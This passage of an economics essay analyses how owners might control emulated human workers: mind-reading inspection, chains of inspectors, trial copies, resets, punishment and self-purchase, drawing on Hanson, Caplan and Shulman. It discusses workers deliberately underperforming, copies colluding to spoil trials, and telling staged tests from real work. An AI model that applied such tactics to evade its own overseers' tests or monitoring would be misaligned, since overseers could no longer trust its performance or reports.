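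Other difficulties come from the concept of effort itself and would remain even with better instruments. *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* (2026) calls mental effort "a somewhat elusive concept" and separates several meanings, including the mental resources that a task draws automatically, which rise with its difficulty, and the effort that a person chooses to add. An owner mainly wants to measure chosen effort, but a hard problem can tax a reluctant worker's brain as well as a willing worker's.

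Brain scans show fairly consistently which regions are active during demanding mental work. *Mental fatigue impairs endurance performance in a time-to-exhaustion handgrip task* (2025) describes two networks that become active whenever people have to hold information in mind, switch between rules or suppress a habitual response. One, which includes parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex, carries out this control. The other, which includes the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, helps determine how much effort a person makes. An emulated engineer would presumably use both networks to solve her owner's problem, but she would also use them to compose a poem or plan an escape.

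Researchers have also looked for a signal of the moment when someone decides whether to try harder. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) describes a theory that the brain has an "effort monitor" that responds when performance falls too low. The person then either works harder or lets performance slip to stay comfortable. An owner would want to observe that choice, but the proposed signal, a brief electrical response associated with making errors, also varies with the rewards people expect and with whether they switch responses. The theory also holds that people can use well-practised skills without much strain, so an expert's brain might show few signs of effort while she did her most valuable work.

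Pupils widen during hard mental work, but they also widen in dim light and when people are frightened or excited. An owner could keep the light constant in a virtual office. Fear would be harder to remove, especially if the emulation knew somebody was measuring her pupils to decide whether to punish her.

Behaviour is easier to measure, but it is no clearer a sign of effort. In *Disentangling the effects of task difficulty and effort on flow experience* (2025), volunteers looked for differences between images, and the researchers took more time or higher accuracy as a sign of more effort. This is reasonable for volunteers in a short experiment, but a worker who was deliberately slow would also take more time, and a very able one could be accurate without trying hard.

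Fatigue also makes readings harder to interpret, because tired people respond to it in different ways, and one of them is to disengage from the task. An owner who saw disengagement in a reading therefore couldn't tell whether the worker was tired or unwilling. Barakat, Brochard and colleagues (2025), in *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex*, look for predictors of effort in brain chemistry. Even if chemistry predicted very well how hard a person tends to try, it would not show how hard she tried on a given day.

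Experimenters deal with some of these confusions by controlling the task. In *Contributions of the basolateral amygdala and nucleus accumbens* (2026), researchers scanned people's brains during a memory task and varied the reward and the mental demand separately on each trial, so they could look for the brain activity that went with each. In ordinary work the two usually rise together, since an owner tends to offer more for solving a harder problem. Even in the laboratory, it was still unclear when the brain processes reward and effort, so Yoshida, Saito and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG while people weighed one against the other in *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition*.

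Neuroscientists can often show that a brain signal rises when the same task gets harder. But an owner would need to know whether one engineer tried harder on a pump than another did on a bridge, and there is no accepted unit of mental effort for that comparison. Experiments on emulations might eventually produce such a unit, at least for copies of the same person.

### An afternoon without output

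Suppose an emulated engineer has to find out why a cooling pump keeps failing. She works from one o'clock until five and hands in nothing. Her owner has a perfect record of the afternoon. To give inspection its best chance, suppose the owner also has software that turns this record into an accurate account of her conscious thoughts:

| Time | What the account shows |
|---|---|
| 1:00 to 1:40 | She goes over an old argument with her brother |
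| 1:40 to 3:40 | She works on a new design that might never fail, then drops it |
| 3:40 to 4:10 | She looks at the drawings and gets nowhere |
| 4:10 to 5:00 | She has found the fault, but decides to report it tomorrow |

The account shows that she spent forty minutes distracted by thoughts of her brother, although a camera in her virtual office would have recorded her sitting at her desk with the drawings open. The owner might still hesitate to count all forty minutes as lost, because people sometimes solve a problem while thinking about something else.

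It also shows whether she delayed deliberately. From ten past four she knew the answer and meant to withhold it, perhaps so that nobody would expect same-day answers in future. This is the ratchet problem, and the field hands who hid their speed from an overseer could not have hidden it from this owner. Even a much coarser record would help. In *The Age of Em*, a detailed forecast of an economy run on emulations, Hanson (2016) expects that owners or emulations could afford to save a copy at least every five minutes of experienced time. He thinks such copies could clarify what someone knew and intended. Saving one every five minutes for four hours would produce 48 copies, enough to identify the five-minute interval in which she found the fault, provided that somebody could interpret them.

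But an engineer who knows that her owner reads her thoughts has a reason to avoid having the incriminating ones. She need not find the answer and then hide it. She can let her attention drift whenever she seems to be getting close, without ever forming a plan to do so. The half hour from 3:40 might be an example, or she might simply have been tired. The account shows what she thought during that time. It doesn't show what she would have thought if she had cared more about the pump, because that never happened. (The owner might run trial copies of her to find out, which raises problems of its own.)

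The two hours on the new design are harder still to assess. Suppose the design would save \$5,000 if it worked, and trying it cost \$200 of her time. If its chance of success was 10%, the attempt was worth \$500 on average and she was right to make it. If the chance was 2%, it was worth only \$100 and she was wasting her owner's money. The owner might learn from the record that she believed the chance was 10%, but would need someone who knows about pumps to judge whether she should have believed it.

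The failure itself barely helps to distinguish a 10% chance of success from a 2% chance, because an attempt like this would fail 90% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. Ten failures in a row would still be only about 2.3 times as likely if the chance were 2% as if it were 10%, and she will probably never make ten attempts similar enough to count together.

The owner may also want to know whether she gave up too soon. An inspector could finish the design to see whether it works, but would then be doing the engineering instead of checking it. Even if the design worked, she might have been right to drop it, given what she knew at 3:40. The answer also depends on what the owner wanted. Spending two hours on a design that might never fail could be sensible if the owner will run the pump for twenty years, but foolish if the pump has to work by Friday. The Roman landowner who wondered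 whether his slave should have been pruning at all had the same problem, and reading the slave's mind would not have solved it.

### The cost of an inspector

Recording the engineer's afternoon would take less storage than it first appears. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an emulated mouse would need 15 to 30 kilobytes of computer memory for each neuron. If the lower figure also held for humans, one saved state of the engineer would take up about 1.3 petabytes. Saving a state every millisecond for four hours would take about 19 zettabytes, roughly seven times their upper estimate for a detailed image of a whole human brain. But the owner could save just her state at one o'clock, everything her senses received afterwards and any random numbers the computer used. Running her again from there would reproduce the afternoon exactly, though the owner would have to pay for the second run.

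Someone or something must then read the record. Ordinary software might catch most distraction at very little cost once researchers knew what to look for. Assessing the pump design would take a mind about as capable as the engineer's, and the obvious choice is another emulation.

Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed. An emulated inspector running ten times as fast would therefore cost about ten times as much per hour but finish in a tenth of the time, so the owner would get the report sooner for about the same total cost.

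Let $c$ be the cost of running an emulation for one hour of experienced time, and suppose an inspector needs $m$ hours to review each hour of work. Reviewing everything adds $mc$ to the cost of each hour the engineer works. In Hanson's forecast, emulations typically do jobs worth a few times the cost of their hardware. If the engineer produces work worth $3c$ an hour and the owner keeps everything above her running cost, he nets $2c$ without inspection. An inspector who reads as fast as the engineer thinks ($m=1$) would cut this to $c$. If the inspector had to retrace the engineer's reasoning and look up what she had overlooked, $m$ could easily reach 2, which would eliminate the profit.

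The owner can save money by inspecting only some afternoons, chosen at random. But the penalty for shirking then has to be larger, because the engineer will often escape it. Return to the worker who gains 10 by shirking, and suppose an inspector reviews a share $s$ of afternoons and reaches the right verdict with probability $q$. To deter shirking, the penalty $P$ has to satisfy

$$P \ge \frac{10}{s(2q-1)}$$

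If verdicts are right 80% of the time, a penalty of about 17 is enough when the owner inspects every afternoon, but it has to be about 167 when the owner inspects a random one in ten. In either case, an engineer who always works loses an average of 3.3 per afternoon to mistaken verdicts. Under random inspection, she loses it in single penalties of about 167, roughly once every fifty afternoons.

If verdicts are always right, she is never punished unfairly, however rarely the owner inspects. Occasional inspection could therefore control distraction and open deceit fairly cheaply. It works much less well for decisions like the one about the pump design, which inspectors would often misjudge.

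### Inspecting the inspector

An emulation that inspects another mind can also be lazy. Reading a mind closely is tedious, and the inspector could easily skim an afternoon of its activity and report no shirking. Cotton planters had a similar problem with the overseers who kept their cotton books.

The owner could appoint a second inspector to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on. If each needs $m$ hours to review an hour of the work below, the total cost of one hour of engineering, including the engineer, is

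$$c(1+m+m^2+\cdots)=\frac{c}{1-m}$$

for any $m$ below 1. At $m=0.5$ this comes to $2c$, which the owner of an engineer who produces $3c$ can afford. At $m=1$ the cost has no limit, so the chain has to stop somewhere with an inspector whom nobody checks. Random inspection helps here too. If each inspector reviews a tenth of the work below and reads it at the speed of thought, the whole chain adds only about 11% to the cost of the engineer.

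Adding inspectors doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes. The best reader of the engineer's mind may be a copy of her, who would recognise her habits and know what she means by a half-formed thought. But a copy would probably also share her opinion of the pump design and her sympathy for tired engineers. Hanson expects favouritism among copies of the same person to be a worse problem than favouritism within families is now, and thinks emulations would need strong rules against it. He also expects the copies of one person to guard their shared reputation, which could make them care more about being useful than about fooling their employer's evaluations. Either effect seems plausible, but Hanson is predicting them from economics and psychology, because no society of emulations exists to study.

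His forecast includes short-lived copies who do auditing and police work. They could examine private information, report only the violations they found, and then end. An owner might like this arrangement because the inspector couldn't keep the engineer's trade secrets. But the owner couldn't tell from a bare report of "no violation" how carefully the inspector had looked.

The owner could test inspectors by giving them some records with known answers. For example, the owner could tell an engineer to idle for an hour, and an inspector who missed the idling in that engineer's record would be careless or dishonest. But the owner doesn't know the correct answer for the abandoned pump design, and would have to pay someone to build the pump or trust the inspector's opinion.

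## What copying and resetting would add to an owner's power

An inspector can't tell from a record what the engineer would have found if she had cared more about the pump, but her owner might find out by running copies of her. Suppose the owner has a saved state from 3:40, the start of the half hour in which she made no progress. The owner starts fifty copies from that state, offers each a large prize for finding the fault, and counts how many find it by four o'clock. If forty-five do, the original was probably dawdling. If only five do, she was probably stuck.

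This test takes about 17 hours of running time to judge half an hour of work, so it would be a poor way to check on one engineer. It would make much more sense for an owner who could apply the result to thousands of copies doing the same job.

### Caplan's argument

Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, proposed using copies this way in July 2016, during a dispute over *The Age of Em*. His argument has five premises, which in slightly different words are:

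1. Most people would not regard emulations as human, and neither would the law.
2. Humans would at first choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, so they could choose slavery if it paid.
3. Apart from moral and legal barriers, an owner's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that he doesn't know what they can do.
4. Cheap copying would remove this ignorance. An owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and then threaten all the other copies with horrible pain if they did worse.
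5. Human control would last, because kinder treatment would cost more as emulations multiplied, and because owners would have picked docile people to copy.

Caplan predicts that a large majority of emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He doesn't recommend this, but he doubts that emulations would be conscious and thinks the outcome would be great if they weren't. The economics doesn't depend on whether emulations are conscious, since the scheme only requires them to react to threats as people do, but the amount of harm depends heavily on it.

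In *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects to Caplan's premises about law and control. He argues that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. But even if he is right about the first volunteers, an owner might later obtain a copy illegally, and the economic part of Caplan's argument would then apply.

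Part of Caplan's argument in Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test* is close to Barzel's theory. Caplan writes that owners treated artisans and city slaves better because they had imperfect information about productivity. This gave owners a selfish reason to offer rewards, which some slaves eventually used to buy their freedom. Caplan expects the rewards to disappear once owners know how productive their slaves are.

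He had explained the connection a month earlier on Econlib. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90% of his slaves. People differ in ability, so an owner who sets a quota high enough to stretch the best workers will punish many who could never meet it. Copies of one person start with the same ability, so if one can meet a quota, the others presumably can too.

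Caplan's claim that ignorance is the owner's only selfish reason for restraint is too strong, since Fenoaltea's point that fear makes people careless would hold even if the owner were not ignorant. Caplan's reliance on docility is also hard to reconcile with his trials, because a truly docile worker would show the owner her full ability if he asked.

### A quota that somebody else has to meet

Cotton planters ran trials too. In a passage that the New Jersey State Library reproduces, Northup describes how the overseer whipped a new hand into picking as fast as he could on his first day in the field, weighed the cotton that night, and expected the same weight every day afterwards. The new hand would have to meet this quota himself, so any speed he hid that day would make his life easier for years.

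Caplan's trial copies are a clever answer to the ratchet problem, in which workers hide their speed so that the owner won't raise their quota. A trial copy doesn't have this reason to hide her speed, because after the trial she either ends or collects her prize, and the other copies have to meet the quota.

It works only if the trial copy doesn't care much about the others. Let $G$ be what she gains by doing her best, $N$ the number of other copies, and $L$ what each of them loses from the higher quota. If she gives another copy's loss a weight of $w$ compared with her own, she will hold back when

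$$wNL > G$$

Suppose the prize is worth 10,000 to the trial copy and each of 1,000 other copies would lose 100. She holds back if she cares about each of them more than a tenth as much as about herself. With a million other copies, anything more than a ten-thousandth is enough. The trial is most valuable to an owner with a huge workforce, but that is also when the trial copy has the most reason to spoil it.

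An emulated person might care quite a lot about her copies. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Shulman expects competition to favour such groups because an employer can copy and delete their members freely. He also argues that even a selfish person would want her copies to care about one another. If A will become B and C, and cares equally about both, she will usually do best if B and C care equally about each other.

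Loyalty of this kind helps the owner only if the copies share the owner's aims. If they are loyal to one another instead, a trial copy might accept deletion to protect the rest. Hanson expects all the copies of one person to negotiate over work as a unit. Such a group would have an interest in keeping quotas low.

Running thirty trial copies also gives the owner an advantage, because the owner needs only one that doesn't hold back. If each copy holds back with a probability of 95%, and they decide independently, the chance that all thirty hold back is only about 21%. But copies with the same memories, in the same room, would probably not decide independently. If they all did the same thing, the owner would learn little more from thirty trials than from one.

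An owner who suspected this could tell the copies different stories. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013), a blog post, suggests starting one saved mind several times and strongly assuring some runs that a claim is true and others that it is false. The same person serves as her own control group. An owner could tell half the copies that their scores will set everyone's quota, and the other half that a hospital urgently needs the answer. If the second group did 30% better, the owner would have a rough measure of how much the first group was hiding. A copy could defeat this test by distrusting both stories.

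### Knowing that it is a trial

Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations they can't tell from reality. An emulation in an unusual situation would then suspect a test, and he thinks this would make emulations especially loyal and reliable. Shulman also mentions staged situations, psychological testing and direct observation of the software as ways to check loyalty.

Secret tests work much better for loyalty than for ability. An emulation who suspects a loyalty test has a reason to behave well, but one who suspects an ability test has a reason to do no more than her quota requires, because a high score could raise the quota. If trials looked exactly like ordinary work, she would have a reason to hold back every day, and the ratchet problem would return.

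So the owner would do better to announce the trial and offer a prize the copy believes she can win. A threat of deletion won't motivate her if she knows the owner deletes every trial copy anyway. The owner has to let the successful ones live, which may be cheap. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), on Hanson's book, gives an example where an emulation costs \$100 a year to run at normal speed. At a thousandth of that speed it costs ten cents a year, which \$10 in a bond paying 1% covers indefinitely. The owner could honestly promise thirty trial copies this retirement for \$300, although each would experience only about a week every twenty years.

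### From one good hour to a year's work

A trial shows what someone can do when the stakes are high, and few people can keep that up. Shulman thinks the gap between a person's peak and average productivity could be very large, because of tiredness, distraction, boredom and sleep. According to Hanson's book, as quoted by Slate Star Codex, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores it at about 1% a minute. On these figures, someone who rests for six minutes after every hour of work produces about 12% less over the day than she would if she stayed fresh. Boredom with the hundredth similar task would lower her output further, and an hour-long trial would not reveal it.

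For short tasks, an owner could avoid the gap by never letting an emulation get tired. Shulman suggests saving an emulation's state regularly, finding the moment of peak productivity, and starting a new copy from that state for each short task. The owner deletes the copy when the task is done. He thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Slate Star Codex describes a surgeon who sleeps well once and is then copied. Each copy operates until she starts to tire, and a fresh one takes the next patient. A one-hour trial would be a fair guide to such work, because the work is also done in a single hour by someone rested.

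Longer work needs longer trials. If thirty trial copies go through the whole job and $N$ copies then do it, the trials raise the cost by a fraction $30/N$, which is 3% for a thousand copies and 300% for ten. Long trials are therefore worthwhile only when a large number of copies do the same job.

In a comment under Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey argued that owners would have excellent information only if tasks were fairly uniform and stayed that way for what emulations would experience as long periods. He estimated that a human owner who checked on ordinary emulations once a day would see them only every three or four years of their lives. He compared the emulations to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. The owner could leave the checking to emulated overseers, who run faster, but would then have to check on the overseers.

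Trial copies can set a fair quota only if the tasks are similar. Suppose the best trial copy finds the fault in the cooling pump in two hours. The next pump might have a fault that takes twenty minutes to find, or one that takes a week. A two-hour limit would let the engineer idle in the first case and punish her unfairly in the second. The owner could run thirty trial copies on the new pump too, but one of them would probably find the fault, and a problem that comes up only once needs no quota after it is solved.

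A score describes the saved state that took the trial, but copies change as they gain experience. An owner who wants the copies to still match their score after a year has to keep resetting them to that state.

### Punishment with a backup

Resetting would change the cost of punishment as well. In the earlier example, where a signal of effort is right with probability $q$ and each unit of punishment costs the owner $k$, rewards are cheaper than threats when $k(1-q)>q$. We can rearrange this as

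$$q<\frac{k}{1+k}$$

Inspection raises $q$. A backup lowers $k$, because much of $k$ was the damage that punishment did to a valuable worker, and the owner of an emulation could restore her from the backup. If $k$ falls to 1, the right side is 0.5. No signal is worse than a coin toss, so rewards are then never cheaper than punishment, even if the owner can barely tell who is working.

| Owner's expected cost per worker | $q=0.6$, $k=2$ | $q=0.6$, $k=0.5$ | $q=0.9$, $k=0.5$ |
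|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 40 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Rewards | 30 | 30 | 11.25 |

With $q$ at 0.6, an owner who had been paying rewards would switch to threats if backups lowered $k$ from 2 to 0.5. Better inspection would save the owner more, but the switch wouldn't depend on it. As before, a worker who did her job would lose far more than the owner saved. If emulations can suffer, a reset removes the damage from the owner's accounts without undoing any of this suffering.

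Dari-Mattiacci counted a slave's training among the things a Roman owner risked losing when he punished the slave. The owner of an emulation could avoid this risk by saving her state just before punishing her and restoring it afterwards. She would keep everything she had learned, and the owner would lose only the cost of running her while she suffered.

But she would then remember idling and not being punished, so she would think she had got away with it. Slaves on a plantation had seen whippings and often been whipped themselves. If an owner erased every punishment, the workers would have no memory of a threat being carried out. The owner could show them recordings, but workers who lived in virtual surroundings might doubt that the recordings were real.

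The threat might also frighten her less. When she decides whether to idle, she considers one future in which she suffers and then ends, and another in which she carries on as if nothing had happened. If she gives them equal weight, the punishment deters her only half as much, so it has to be twice as severe to have the same effect. If she thinks of the first future as something she won't remember, the punishment may deter her far less than that. Hanson expects most emulations to think this way about copies who end after a short task. That attitude would help an owner who wants to delete copies freely, but it would also make them harder to frighten with a punishment they will forget.

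Resets would also make collective resistance difficult. On the Carolina rice coast, slaves defended the customary size of the task through disputes that people remembered for years. Shulman suggests replacing each copy after a short period with a fresh one from the same saved state, which would stop its loyalties from drifting. Hanson expects managers to return depressed or lovesick emulations to a version from before the trouble began. An owner could do the same to a worker who had begun to resent her quota, leaving her with no memory of the grievance.

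### What a reset destroys

Resetting workers to keep them fresh and loyal erases what they learn on the job. Hanson estimates that copies who work for a day or less and then end or retire reduce costs by a factor of two or three, but they lose the chance to learn from their tasks. As a rough test, if a worker who keeps her memories costs twice as much per hour, her experience must make each hour at least twice as valuable to be worth the expense.

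Few jobs would pass that test if every worker had to learn separately, but one emulation can learn for many, so the owner pays for the learning only once. Shulman suggests that when a job takes longer than the peak state lasts, the owner could let an emulation study the problem, save her state again, and make copies from that point to do the short parts.

Resetting every copy to a single saved mind works less well when the copies learn different things. Suppose a thousand engineers each spend a day on a different pump. The owner can keep the memories of any one of them as tomorrow's starting point, but there may be no way to combine all thousand days of memories in one mind. Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, makes this objection. The copy who is best at the average task may be much worse at each task than a copy who has specialised in it, and Hanson thinks the loss of innovation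 could be serious. Written notes would preserve some of what the other 999 engineers had learned, though probably not their feel for a particular machine.

Resets would also cause problems with clients. After a reset, an engineer would not remember a client she had worked with for a year, though the client would remember her. She could read a file about their past meetings, but she would have to rely on the file or the client to know what she had promised. Some clients would accept this from a repair service, but someone looking for a lawyer or a business partner would probably prefer an emulation who remembered them.

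The owner therefore has to choose between resetting a worker's memory every day and letting her keep it. With a daily reset, she has no future quota to worry about and no time to form a grudge, but she is always new to the job. If she keeps her memories, she becomes more valuable as she learns, but she can also learn that her owner raises the quotas of people who show their full ability.

### Promises to someone who will forget

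Slaves who saved to buy their freedom relied partly on what they had seen their owners do for others. An emulation who knows her owner can reset her can't rely on her memory like this. The owner might promise her a month's holiday for a week of hard work, get the work, reset her to the start of the week, and make the same promise again, which she would believe for the same reasons as before.

A few dishonest owners could make honest owners' promises hard to believe. Suppose a hundred owners make this promise. Ninety-nine make it once and keep it. The other makes it to the same emulation a thousand times and breaks it every time. That makes 99 kept promises and 1,000 broken ones. An emulation who hears the promise and can't tell which of these occasions she is in should give it only about a 9% chance of being kept, even though 99% of the owners are honest.

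An owner's reputation won't deter him from cheating if nobody remembers what he did. In the earlier calculation, an owner who cheated one slave lost the extra work all the others had been doing out of hope. If he can reset the others too, he loses nothing. Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of when and from whom they were copied, and such a record could reveal the reset. But somebody other than the owner would have to keep it, and the emulation would need a way to consult it that the owner couldn't fake.

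The owner can fake rewards as well as promises. A bank balance in a virtual office is only a number on a screen that the owner controls. An owner could even stage an emulation's release and let her live in a virtual town that she took for the free world. The owner would have to keep paying to run her for as long as the deception lasted. If her life there were pleasant, she would be getting some of what the owner had promised, although not her freedom.

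Copying offers a subtler method. In another of Slate Star Codex's examples, one emulation takes a holiday every day. Each morning the owner makes a thousand copies of her, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant holidays, though at any moment 99.9% of the emulations are working.

The memory is accurate, and it might well put her in a good mood. But it gives her no particular reason to work, because she has already had the holiday and keeps the memory whether she works or idles. To influence her effort, a reward has to depend on what she does next. The owner could choose the copy who worked best that day and let her take tomorrow's holiday. This would be a real incentive, and the owner would grant only one holiday for a thousand days of work.

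How well the holiday worked as an incentive would depend on what she counted as her own future. If she cared only about the copy she now was, she would have roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it. If she counted any copy's holiday as hers, a single holiday would reward all thousand copies, but she would have little reason to compete for it. She would also be the kind of person who held back in Caplan's trials to protect the others.

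Resets make punishment cheap for the owner, and copies can make rewards cheap too. Let each unit of reward cost the owner $j$ instead of 1. Rewards are then cheaper than threats when

$$k(1-q)>jq$$

With $q=0.6$ and $k=0.5$, rewards are cheaper than threats if $j$ is below a third. An hour of leisure in a beautiful virtual house costs only the computing time, so $j$ might easily be that low if the emulation believes she will get the hour. At $q=0.9$, $j$ would have to be below about 0.06. Better inspection would still favour threats, but cheap punishment alone doesn't make them cheaper than rewards.

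### Buying freedom from an owner who keeps a copy

A planter who sold a slave her freedom lost a worker. The owner of an emulation could free one copy and start another from a saved state, so it isn't obvious what an emulation that bought its freedom would be paying for.

Return to the slave who yields \$70 a year for twenty years and is worth \$687 at 8% interest, and suppose that she is an emulation. Her owner runs a thousand copies of her, each yielding \$70 a year, and can make another for \$5. (All these figures are invented.) The least that the owner would accept depends on what is for sale:

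| What she buys | What the owner loses | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom for one copy, without the right to copy herself | The cost of a replacement | \$5 |
| Freedom for one copy, with the right to copy herself | Perhaps the whole market for her work | Up to about \$687,000 |
| Freedom for every copy, and all the saved states | All income from her | About \$687,000 |

An emulation's right to copy herself is expensive because, once freed, she could fill the market with copies who were also free and undercut her former owner. An owner might therefore sell freedom only to emulations who agreed not to copy themselves.

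Even without that right, the owner could charge a copy far more than \$5 for its freedom, since he is the only possible seller. But honouring the bargain costs him only the \$5 needed to replace the freed copy, so he has less reason to cheat. In the earlier calculation, an owner of a slave worth \$600 needed at least five other slaves who would stop working hard if he broke his word. When freeing a worker costs only \$5, one other worker who would remember is enough. Copying could make self-purchase a more attractive concession than it was for a planter, as long as the owner left at least one other worker's memory intact.

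Low wages would make an emulation's freedom cheap in dollars but still slow to buy. Hanson thinks that emulations would earn so little above their running costs that owning them would bring hardly any profit. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* uses a surplus of 0.1% as an example, and notes that monitoring would use it all up if it cost the same amount. If running an emulation costs \$1,000 a year and she produces \$1 more than that, twenty years of her surplus are worth less than \$10. At that price, buying her freedom would take almost ten years of everything she produced above her running costs.

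She is in the most danger when she pays for her freedom. After years of saving and learning, she is worth more than the old saved state, so the owner has a strong reason to save her again just before letting her go. One copy then leaves free, while another wakes up in the same office, still a slave, remembering that she paid the full price. Something similar happened to Moses Grandy, whose owner took his \$600 and then sold him, but here the owner has also kept the promise by freeing one copy.

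How much such a bargain should be worth to her depends on whether she regards both copies as her future. If she gives equal weight to the copy who leaves and the copy who stays, freedom is worth half as much to her. If the owner starts a thousand more slaves from her final state and she weights them all equally, it is worth almost nothing. Philosophers disagree even about simpler cases. Shulman cites a survey that asked them about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies.

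She would therefore want the contract to cover her saved states as well as her release. Hanson expects emulations who can veto copies of themselves to feel a stronger ownership of their existence, and an owner could sell this veto as a separate attribute. She might be able to afford a limited version. The owner could keep the old saved state, whose copies still earn \$70 a year each, and promise to destroy every state saved after she began paying. No copy who remembered the bargain would then remain a slave, though the owner would lose any skills she had gained since the payments began.

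She couldn't easily check that the owner had kept this promise, because a saved mind is a file and the owner could hide another copy anywhere. Thieves could hide one too. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation looks comparatively safe if people can enforce property rights in computing time, and is more likely to be destabilising if computing time is easy to steal. The paper focuses more on catastrophes and geopolitics than on one worker's contract, but an emulation who has bought her freedom also needs computing time that nobody can take from her.

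Secure computers protect whoever controls them, so they would not be enough to protect her. If her former owner controls the machine, good security keeps out thieves, but also any inspector looking for the missing copy. She would need a court that could search the owner's machines, and a reason to believe that the court was real.

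## Whether complex work would still require concessions

Copying and resetting would make it easier for an owner to use threats, and would make his promises harder to believe. Hanson nevertheless expected few emulations to be slaves, mainly because most of their jobs would be complicated. He gave his reasons in a mid-2016 Overcoming Bias post, *The Future of Slavery*, and Caplan responded with his numbered argument.

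### Hanson's four packages

Hanson distinguishes three rights, to control a person's pain, actions and income. An owner may hold all three or give some up, and Hanson describes four common ways of dividing them, which he calls packages. The table adds arrangements from the history of slavery to his examples.

| Package | Pain | Actions | Income | Historical arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | Owner threatens it and often inflicts it | Owner dictates them | Owner takes it | Galley rowing, silver mining, cotton picking |
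| Mixed control | Owner rarely inflicts it | Slave decides many details | Slave keeps a residual | Skilled artisans, rice tasks, the Roman peculium |
| Debt | Lender may impose it in rare cases | Debtor chooses job and home | Debtor keeps what is left after payments | Self-hire, sharecropping |
| Ransom | Slave or friends buy this right | Slave or friends buy this right | Slave or friends buy this right | Self-purchase |

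Some of these matches are only approximate. Frederick Douglass paid Hugh Auld every week, as a debtor might, but no number of payments would have cleared the debt. Ransom often turned into debt, as when Alexander Hays got his freedom on credit.

Hanson thinks slavery has declined because states and credit markets grew stronger, wars became rarer, people became richer, and machines took over simple work, leaving jobs that were more complex and easier to sabotage. He can think of only two changes that favour slavery: it has become easier to monitor people and to stop them from escaping. If all these trends continued in the same proportions, slavery would keep declining.

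He expects most of these concessions to continue in a world of emulations. An engineer who resents her owner could leave a fault in a pump that nobody finds for years, so her goodwill would be worth paying for. Poverty has often pushed people into slavery, and emulations would earn less than people do now, but a poor emulation could reduce its expenses by running more slowly and so stay free.

Hanson concedes that full control would probably suit some jobs and that, if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill all of them. But he thinks mixed control or debt would suit typical jobs, and that an employer would gain little by also owning the worker because "debt should be good enough."

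This argument depends on the trends keeping their proportions, which is its weak point. An overseer on horseback could watch only one end of a row at a time, but the owner of an emulation could record all her thoughts. She also couldn't escape from a computer with no outside connection, so her owner wouldn't need anything like the slave patrols that searched the roads at night. Changes this large could outweigh all the opposing trends. Complex work would still protect her to some extent, because her owner could detect idling from a record of her thoughts much more easily than poor judgement.

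Hanson also understated how common slavery was in the American South. He put slaves at about 10% of the population, and has cited the rarity of slavery as evidence against Caplan. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, replied that the share ranged from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Hansen also questioned the suggestion that owners didn't turn slaves into debtors because credit markets failed, since historians have found well-developed markets in credit for buying slaves. But the borrowers in those markets were planters, who could offer slaves as security. Slaves had nothing comparable to offer, so they could have found credit almost unobtainable even where planters borrowed easily.

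### Terror and the Soviet bomb

Hanson relied on research on worker motivation, which finds threats of pain useful only for routine physical work. Caplan replied on Econlib that this research is about people who can quit. Employers who hurt free workers would lose them, so the rarity of the practice is little evidence of how it would affect slaves. When Hanson asked who would think that torture could make the world's few hundred most productive people more productive in the long run, Caplan said that he would, if they couldn't quit.

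Caplan's example was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who "worked in the shadow of death" and quickly built a bomb. He is right about the limits of the research, so a good historical case would be important evidence.

The scientists had reason to be afraid. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018, the historian says that Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, kept a representative in every nuclear plant. One of these men told Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, that he received many letters about Khariton but didn't believe any of them. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, wrote that Stalin and Beria had a list of scientists to arrest if the first test failed. Holloway says that nobody has found such a list and doubts that it existed, but he thinks the story shows what the scientists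 believed was at stake.

The Soviet bomb scientists had other reasons to work hard. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) reports Holloway's finding that they thought their country needed the bomb to defend itself, and welcomed the chance to prove the worth of Soviet science. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, later wrote that he and his colleagues considered the work absolutely necessary for a balance in the world.

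Scientists could also refuse, if they did it quietly. Sakharov turned down the atomic project more than once before joining the work on the hydrogen bomb. Pyotr Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who couldn't read the score, and asked Stalin to show Beria the letter. Kapitsa was out of the project by mid-1946, but lived to win a Nobel Prize in 1978.

The state paid its scientists well, too. *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946) records a meeting that January at which Stalin promised the project's scientific director that several thousand people would live "better than very well", with country houses and cars. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov, in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, describe high wages, good housing and extra food at the bomb laboratory while the rest of the country was still on ration cards.

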